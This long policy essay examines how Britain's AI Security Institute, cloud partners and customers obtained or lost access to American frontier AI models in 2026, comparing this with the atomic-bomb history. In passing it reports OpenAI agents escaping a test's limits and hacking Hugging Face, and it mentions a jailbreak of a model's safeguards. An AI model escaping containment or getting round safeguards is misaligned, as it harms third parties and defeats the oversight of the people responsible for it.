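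Before the American government intervened in AISI's work, British politicians were asking whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were enough. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether those commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new laws (the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

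### What the testers receive

AISI has more access than a customer does. In the weeks before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, AISI, American officials, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours looking for ways round the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). AISI can also test some models with the safeguards switched off, which shows what the models could do for someone who got round the safeguards.

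A developer can arrange such tests without revealing its training methods or handing over the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. AISI can therefore find out what a model does without learning how to build one, much as a guest at a weapons test learns the size of the explosion.

AISI has no right to see a particular model and no power to stop a release. In a letter to the prime minister, summarised by Inc. Russia, AISI warned that governments may learn late about models that companies use internally for months or never release.

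The terms of access are vague even where everyone is willing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that developers and outside testers have no shared understanding of what "sufficient" access means. The European Union has a firmer legal position, because its AI Act lets its AI Office request information from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models. But RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to open up to an office that also regulates them. The British approach may therefore produce better access while relations are good, but much less if they deteriorate.

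### The June directive

On 2 June 2026 the White House published an executive order that gave the American government an early look at the most capable models, before any other "trusted partner". The preview was voluntary, and the threshold for inclusion was classified. Anthropic announced wider access to its Mythos models the same day, partly to satisfy European organisations that had felt left out.

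Ten days later, when Fable 5 had been on general release for three days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive. It required the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced that evening that it was shutting off both models for every customer, including Americans, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying. A service with hundreds of millions of users does not normally know their nationalities. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, told companies to consider whether they now needed a way to check.

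The legal authority came from export control law. Lutnick's stated concern was with "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, which is the language of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That Act lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of sensitive technology. American export rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an export order could apply to employees in California.

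It was unclear whether this authority covered a chatbot. Fable 5's customers sent questions to Anthropic's computers and received answers, but they never received the model's weights. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Anthropic could have tried a similar argument but chose to comply, while protesting that the government should block models only through a transparent process set out in statute.

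The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix the flaws. By its account, this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play the problem down, and without details from the government, an ally could not easily judge who was right.

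A ban on foreigners was an odd remedy for the flaw, whatever it was, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American. The likeliest explanation is that export control was the quickest legal tool available. The directive made no exception for allies, so it also barred the British testers who had just spent weeks looking for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards. British scientists had similarly lost access to their own recent papers in 1946.

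Access began to return on 30 June, eighteen days after the directive. Allied governments seem to have played little part in restoring it. European leaders met Trump and the heads of the AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian, and President Macron of France met separately with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to RUSI, the leaders did not discuss the directive. The useful negotiation was between the White House and Anthropic, which were working on a way to assess how serious a flaw in a model is.

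### The September request and the October reversal

The next restriction came in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and did not give it to AISI. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Business Standard, that the company had offered the institute no explanation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by 25 September Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model for testing.

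On 24 September, Politico offered an explanation, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

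This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding security flaws gives its first users a head start in repairing them. Any government would like to repair its own systems first. But Britain has the same reason to want the model early, and it uses much of the same software.

The official also claimed that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's work on Fable 5 before the June launch, or with its director Henry de Zoete's statement to a parliamentary committee in September that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). Perhaps the official meant only that the Americans always look first, which would have left AISI time to test both models. In that case, what changed in September was how long Britain had to wait.

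The White House had only asked, so it needed no particular legal authority, and the companies were free to refuse. But the same administration had shut down two of Anthropic's models by letter in June, and RUSI had already observed that a government can command what companies offer voluntarily. Anthropic would have needed a very good reason to refuse on AISI's behalf.

The request was embarrassing for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who had met Trump in New York two days before the Politico story and had spent the week promoting AISI as a leader in international AI safety. His government said in a statement that AISI "continues to work closely" with Washington and with both companies. Officials played down the request's effect, and the government did not criticise the Americans in public.

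Less than three weeks later, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. Reuters relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that AISI would be able to test models before release. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited conversations at a recent summit with King Charles. Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the early accounts of the reversal all came from the British side.

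When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country depending on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed" about whether any settlement would last (NDTV Profit). He was still very confident that AISI would get to test the latest generation of models.

He was right about OpenAI's models. On 1 December AISI published the results of a test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra both broke through it. The network had no human defenders, and the models had no safeguards. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en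 gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* adds that OpenAI had given AISI a version from before the model's release in November.

These results show what Britain stands to lose. Its National Cyber Security Centre used them to warn organisations that any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. The results do not show whether Anthropic has also resumed sharing its models. AISI plans more tests on other companies' models.

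### What the November rule removed

The American government once had a rule specifically for exporting frontier models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. A company needed a licence to export such weights to any country, and BIS would refuse applications by default (Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025)).

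*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's summary, describes an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which let companies headquartered in certain allied and partner countries receive controlled weights without an individual licence.

The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and a new rule formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the control on weights and the allied exception are both gone. Little changed in practice, because the old rule was already not being enforced. But it had stated publicly which models it covered and which countries got better treatment, while the June directive gave allies no threshold they could check and no list of favored countries.

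Keeping the old exception would not have helped AISI much, because the exception dealt with companies that wanted to receive weights, and AISI wanted to test models on someone else's computers. For the same reason, it might not have protected Fable 5's foreign customers either.

The new rule is mainly about chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop restricted buyers from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The rule mainly targets companies based in China, in other countries under an American arms embargo, and in Macau.

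The rule also affects some friendlier countries, including Thailand, a treaty ally of the United States. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain buyers. Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status, which makes it harder to have their chips manufactured. BIS can add more countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and is taking comments until 19 January 2027, although the rule is already in force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that parts of the rule surprised the industry.

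Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of computing power. BIS had supported the act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, but then issued its rule without waiting for Congress to pass the bill. The bill does not set terms for allied governments that want to test American models. A statute that did, whether it allowed or restricted such testing, would matter more than anything the administration did in 2026.

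### How far the atomic comparison holds

| | Britain and the atomic bomb | Allied governments and American AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Secret agreements that the president signed | Voluntary arrangements with companies, and ordinary purchases |
| Security concern | A spy in the joint programme | A suspected jailbreak in June, and the security of American systems in September |
| American instrument | An act of Congress | A Commerce Department letter, then a White House request |
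| How access returned | Congress amended the law | The administration changed its mind |
| Length of exclusion | Twelve years | Eighteen days in June, and a matter of weeks in the autumn |
| What the partner could offer | Early research, scientists and a claim on the ore | Skilled testing, customers and, from some allies, parts of the chip supply chain |

Britain's assurances from the United States were weak in both periods, but in different ways. Attlee could at least point to a commitment Truman had signed, whereas the US government had promised AISI nothing and could interrupt the testing without breaking its word. It is therefore hard to call the events of 2026 an instance of domestic law overriding a foreign commitment.

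A better parallel is the year before the McMahon Act, when Truman's officials had stopped sharing information with Britain but he could still have ordered them to resume. The restrictions of 2026 also never became law. The administration had imposed them without Congress, so it could lift them quickly and bring them back just as quickly. Allies have more to fear from a statute, because a friendly president could not undo it alone, as Eisenhower found with the McMahon Act.

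In 1946 the Nunn May spy case gave senators a reason to distrust Britain in particular, whereas in 2026 Britain lost access even though nobody had suggested that AISI had leaked anything. Better British security might have softened the McMahon Act a little, but it could not have prevented the June directive.

Britain's bargaining position is probably weaker now than in 1947, when it had uranium that the American plants needed. AISI's testing is valuable, but the United States has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and could build up any expertise it lacked. The closest equivalent to uranium today is the chip supply chain, which Britain does not control. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea supplies much of their memory. Restricting these supplies could cause American developers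 real trouble, but it would also hurt the supplying countries' own industries.

The largest difference from the atomic case is the role of companies. Groves's plants had no customers, so nobody in the United States lost money when Congress cut Britain off. Anthropic lost its whole market for two models overnight, and it said publicly that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It therefore had a strong reason to press for a quick settlement, and allied customers benefited without having to negotiate. A developer's interests can also work against an ally. When Washington asked Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, the company apparently cared more about good relations with its own government than about AISI.

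Most models eventually go on sale, which also helps allies. No foreign government could buy a plutonium bomb in 1947, whereas anyone can now pay to use a released model. Allies can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that the best recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government that loses access to American models therefore falls back by several months, at least in this field. Britain needed more than five years after January 1947 to test a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. But the leading open models in AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese, and an American ally may not want to use them for government work.

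Britain helped to invent the atomic bomb, whereas AISI mostly tests what others have invented. (Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, but it belongs to an American company.) Britain therefore has a weaker claim to access on grounds of fairness, and it keeps less when access ends. The scientists who came home from Los Alamos knew how to design a weapon, while AISI's testers learn how a particular model behaves, and that knowledge loses much of its value when the next model appears.

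### Proposals for an allied project

Allies could avoid depending on American goodwill by building the models jointly with the United States. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested this in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, citing the Quebec Agreement as a precedent. He wanted the United States and its closest democratic allies to form a coalition to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their part of the chip supply chain, and other allies their industry. He thought that sharing the project would also constrain how any one government used the result. Under his plan, a wider group of countries would receive the peaceful benefits if they gave up rival projects.

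The Quebec Agreement pooled resources and required mutual consent, but it is a poor model for a lasting alliance because information sharing stopped two years after the signing. If a president signed a similar agreement for AI without going to Congress, Congress could later pass a law that cut the allies off, as it did with the McMahon Act.

Putting most of the data centres in the United States would be efficient, as it was for the plutonium reactors, but it would leave the allies with few or none of their own if the partnership ended. Private companies also own the models, whereas the American government owned the atomic project that Roosevelt offered to share with Churchill. A president today would first have to buy or commandeer the models, or persuade the companies to join.

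The history better supports a more modest version of the idea. British scientists kept what they had learned at Los Alamos, and the 1958 agreement has lasted partly because Congress authorised it. An allied AI project along those lines would need legislation from the start, and allied researchers would have to work on the models themselves rather than only test the finished product.

Meanwhile, some allies are trying to build their own AI models. A group of British companies that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and the European Commission has proposed legislation to expand Europe's computing infrastructure. RUSI doubts that such projects will bring real independence, which is reasonable given the cost of keeping up with American developers. A national model might still be worth having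 even if it fell short of the frontier. Britain eventually qualified for American help by building its own bomb, but the United States has not promised similar help to allies that build respectable AI models today.

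## Cloud providers, investors and customers of AI developers

Several American technology companies have much closer ties to the leading AI developers than any allied government does. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. These companies have contracts they can enforce in court, whereas Attlee could only appeal to Truman, and AISI depends on the developers' goodwill. But owning part of a developer, or running its models in a data centre, does not by itself give a company any right to the technology.

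### Four positions

A supplier of computing power rents out chips, buildings and electricity. It knows how many chips the developer is using and how busy they are, but it generally has no right to know what they are computing. A model's weights belong to the developer even when they are stored on the supplier's machines. A supplier that copied them would break its contract and probably steal a trade secret. Developers also protect themselves with encryption and access controls.

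A reseller offers the model to its own customers, as Microsoft does through its cloud platform, Azure. Cursor, a programming tool, does something similar by letting its users choose between models from different developers. A reseller may run the model on its own machines, but only to answer customers' requests, and it can sell only the versions the developer supplies.

A licensee is the only partner with a right to the technology itself. Depending on the licence, it might build the model into its own products, adapt it or study how it works. The right covers only what the licence states, so permission to run a finished model does not include the methods for training the next one.

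A shareholder in an AI developer owns part of the company but not its models. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI becomes more valuable if OpenAI does well, and shareholders may get votes and financial information, but a minority shareholder can't demand a copy of the weights.

Microsoft holds all four positions at OpenAI, and the two companies have published more about their terms than most.

### Microsoft's licence

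Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. It became OpenAI's only cloud supplier and the only company that could provide OpenAI's technology to businesses, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. But Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had defined as AI that could do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as a person. Fortune (2025) explains that OpenAI alone could decide when this had happened, and might have used that decision to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

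Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. "Research" meant the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models, and included models "intended for internal deployment or research only".

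Suppose the panel had verified AGI in 2028, and a year later OpenAI had trained two models, one for sale and a stronger one for its own researchers. Microsoft could have used the first through 2032, but its rights to internal models like the second would have lapsed just as those models were becoming most valuable.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others and sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Six months after the change, Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) still described the April agreement as the basis of OpenAI's payments.

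| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models and products, plus research, which includes internal models | Models and products; no mention of research |
| Exclusive? | Yes, until AGI | No |
| Duration | Through 2032; for research, until verified AGI or through 2030 | Through 2032 |
| Exit | No published procedure | No published procedure |
| Arbiter | An expert panel, on AGI only | None mentioned |
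| Effect of a new law | No published provision | No published provision |

Willison (2026) and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is no longer in force. Willison notes that in February the companies were still saying that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. His conclusion is convincing for the payments, but it does not settle what happened to Microsoft's research rights. The companies called the April deal an amendment, so the panel and its power to end those rights may still exist. But the companies may equally have dropped the research rights altogether, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the contract.

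Microsoft's licence is still more secure than Britain's position under the Quebec Agreement. It has a fixed end date in 2032, which both companies can plan for. If OpenAI breaks the contract, Microsoft can seek damages, whereas Britain could only complain to the Combined Policy Committee. The full contract almost certainly also has rules on termination and disputes, which the Quebec Agreement lacked. Those terms are unpublished, but companies rarely sign a deal of this size without them.

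But a contract cannot protect Microsoft against a new statute. If Congress banned developers from sharing certain models, OpenAI would have to obey, and a court would probably excuse it from that part of the deal. Under an export order like the one in June 2026, Microsoft's American engineers could keep using the model but its foreign staff and customers could not, so a licence through 2032 would be worth much less while the order lasted.

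Microsoft has also begun preparing to do without OpenAI. The October terms allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 it was turning to its own frontier models. Unlike Britain, which had to build its bomb after the Americans had cut it off, Microsoft can develop its models while OpenAI's are still available to it.

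### Amazon and Google

Amazon's and Google's announcements about Anthropic contain much less about rights. In November 2024 Amazon said it was doubling its investment to $8 billion and would remain a minority shareholder. Anthropic named Amazon's cloud business as its main cloud and training partner. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Amazon and Google also resell Anthropic's Claude models.

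Judging by the two announcements, Amazon and Google are Anthropic's suppliers, resellers and shareholders, but not its licensees. Neither announcement describes a licence like Microsoft's, an end date for one or a procedure for AGI. If Anthropic stopped selling through Amazon or Google, that company would keep its shares and data centres but would apparently have no right to continue running Claude.

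A developer cannot assume its investors will put its interests first. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic but still took a step that hurt the company. According to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, Amazon told the American government that it had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and this tip triggered the June directive. Amazon has not published its report, and a security researcher who says she has seen it disputes that the method was a jailbreak. Amazon may well have acted responsibly, since it runs a lot of other companies' software and has good reason to worry about hacking tools.

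### Who kept Mythos Preview

The June directive covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic also supplied an older model, Mythos Preview, to about 200 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding security flaws in important software. The directive did not explicitly mention Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

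Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, confirmed publicly that they still had Mythos Preview. OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order* says that banks and technology firms were using it too, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been about to join Glasswing when it learned that it would not get access.

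Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept access. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes ENISA's agreement as covering Mythos 5, one of the two models in the directive. If that is right, Cisco and Dragos kept access because they were already using an older model, not because they are American, and ENISA missed out because it was waiting for the new one.

Nationality clearly mattered two weeks later, when the government began to relax the ban. Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, DW reports, but a foreign electricity company with the same contract would have had to wait.

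Some customers may not have known they depended on a suspended model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check the model names and fallback settings in their software, because a program that automatically adopts the latest model might have been sending requests to Fable 5. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. This was sensible because an American order cannot switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded.

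### Cursor's change of owner

A developer can also cut off a customer without any government order. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would not give Cursor new models in the meantime.

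OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Elon Musk's takeover. It also cited Musk's admission under oath that his AI company xAI, which SpaceX has since absorbed, had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

This was a reasonable concern, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw, because it and SpaceX are rivals. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI unit. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of anything, and it praised the Cursor team, which it had worked with for nearly four years.

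OpenAI did not carry out the shutoff. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November without setting a new deadline. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement under which Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and get the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* adds that the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

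OpenAI did not explain why it had changed its mind. According to Clubic, TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI did not want to lose a popular programming tool before going public, and that SpaceX might want OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been confirmed.

Cursor's contract gave it eleven weeks' notice, but a notice period only protects access to existing models. If OpenAI did as it said, Cursor had to compete through the autumn without Astra, and its users could easily have moved to a tool that had it.

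### Models that never go on sale

Most rights to a developer's technology are of little use if the developer keeps its best model for internal deployment. A reseller could not sell that model. OpenAI promised in April that its products would normally ship first on Azure, but the promise would not apply to a model that only its own researchers use. The company supplying the chips may see that they are in use, but it will not necessarily know whether they are training a model, serving customers or running a thousand automated researchers. Shareholders may profit from the model without learning what it can do.

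A licensee's rights depend on how the licence defines its terms. Microsoft's April licence to "models and products" probably excludes OpenAI's internal models, although read literally it could cover every model OpenAI makes. The October terms classed internal models as research, separately from models and products, and the April announcement mentions only models and products. Unless the research clause survived the amendment, Microsoft may have no right to internal models.

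A similar gap appears in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, an American developer called OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with AISI before deployment. But OpenBrain counts only external deployment, so the British know nothing about the powerful model it is using internally. The scenario is not evidence of what AISI's real arrangements say. But the October 2025 terms show that real companies do separate internal models from the rest when they draft contracts, so AISI would be wise to have "deployment" defined.

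*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warned that a company could use its best models to speed up its own research while outsiders knew little about its progress. Among other measures, it proposed that developers share specific information about internal use with selected outsiders, including governments. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 partly meets this proposal by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not give cloud partners or British testers any right to see the summaries.

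Developers can have good reasons for keeping a model to themselves. It may be unfinished or too dangerous to release, and each outside copy is another that someone could steal. A partner that wants access to internal models should expect to meet strict security conditions, as the British scientists did at Los Alamos.

### Computing power and uranium

A cloud provider seems at first to have a stronger version of the advantage that uranium gave Britain in 1947. AI developers need large amounts of computing power to train their models and serve customers. A provider could interrupt a developer's service immediately by switching off its machines, whereas the American plants had enough uranium to keep running for some time.

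Microsoft's experience suggests that this advantage does not last. It began as OpenAI's only cloud supplier, but when OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could provide, it turned to other companies, including Oracle and SoftBank, its partners in a $500 billion data-centre project called Stargate. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, although OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI later planned to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in return. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action.

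Scarcity weakened Microsoft's position because the company could not meet the demand itself and rivals were eager to do so. In the 1940s, by contrast, Britain and the United States had no comparable alternative to the Congo's ore.

Withholding computing power also costs a provider more than withholding uranium cost Britain. Britain had no immediate use for its surplus ore, but a data centre earns nothing while its chips are idle. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Some of that is shared revenue rather than payment for computing, and Microsoft could probably rent the chips to somebody else. But withholding them would also damage a company in which Microsoft still owns 24 percent.

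The same incentive can keep rivals doing business with each other. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity, although SpaceX develops competing models. That revenue gives SpaceX a good reason to keep supplying the capacity.

A sudden cutoff would still be a serious threat. A developer could not quickly move gigawatts of computing to another supplier, and might have to rewrite its software to run on different chips. Building its own data centres would take years. A supplier therefore has the most influence when a contract is up for renewal or the developer urgently needs more capacity, and less once new data centres open.

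A supplier that switched off the machines mid-contract would face a claim for damages and perhaps a court order to switch them back on. The American government might also intervene, because the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies give priority to contracts that national defence requires. A provider therefore might not be allowed to cut off a developer that the military relied on. A foreign cloud company could not have avoided the June directive, however much computing power it had.

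Microsoft's most successful bargain with OpenAI probably depended more on OpenAI's need for its consent than on OpenAI's need for its chips. In 2025 OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft agreed after almost a year of difficult negotiations. The deal extended Microsoft's rights through 2032 and ended OpenAI's sole control over the decision about AGI. Microsoft bargained while its partner still needed something that nobody else could supply, as Sir John Anderson had urged Churchill to do in 1942.
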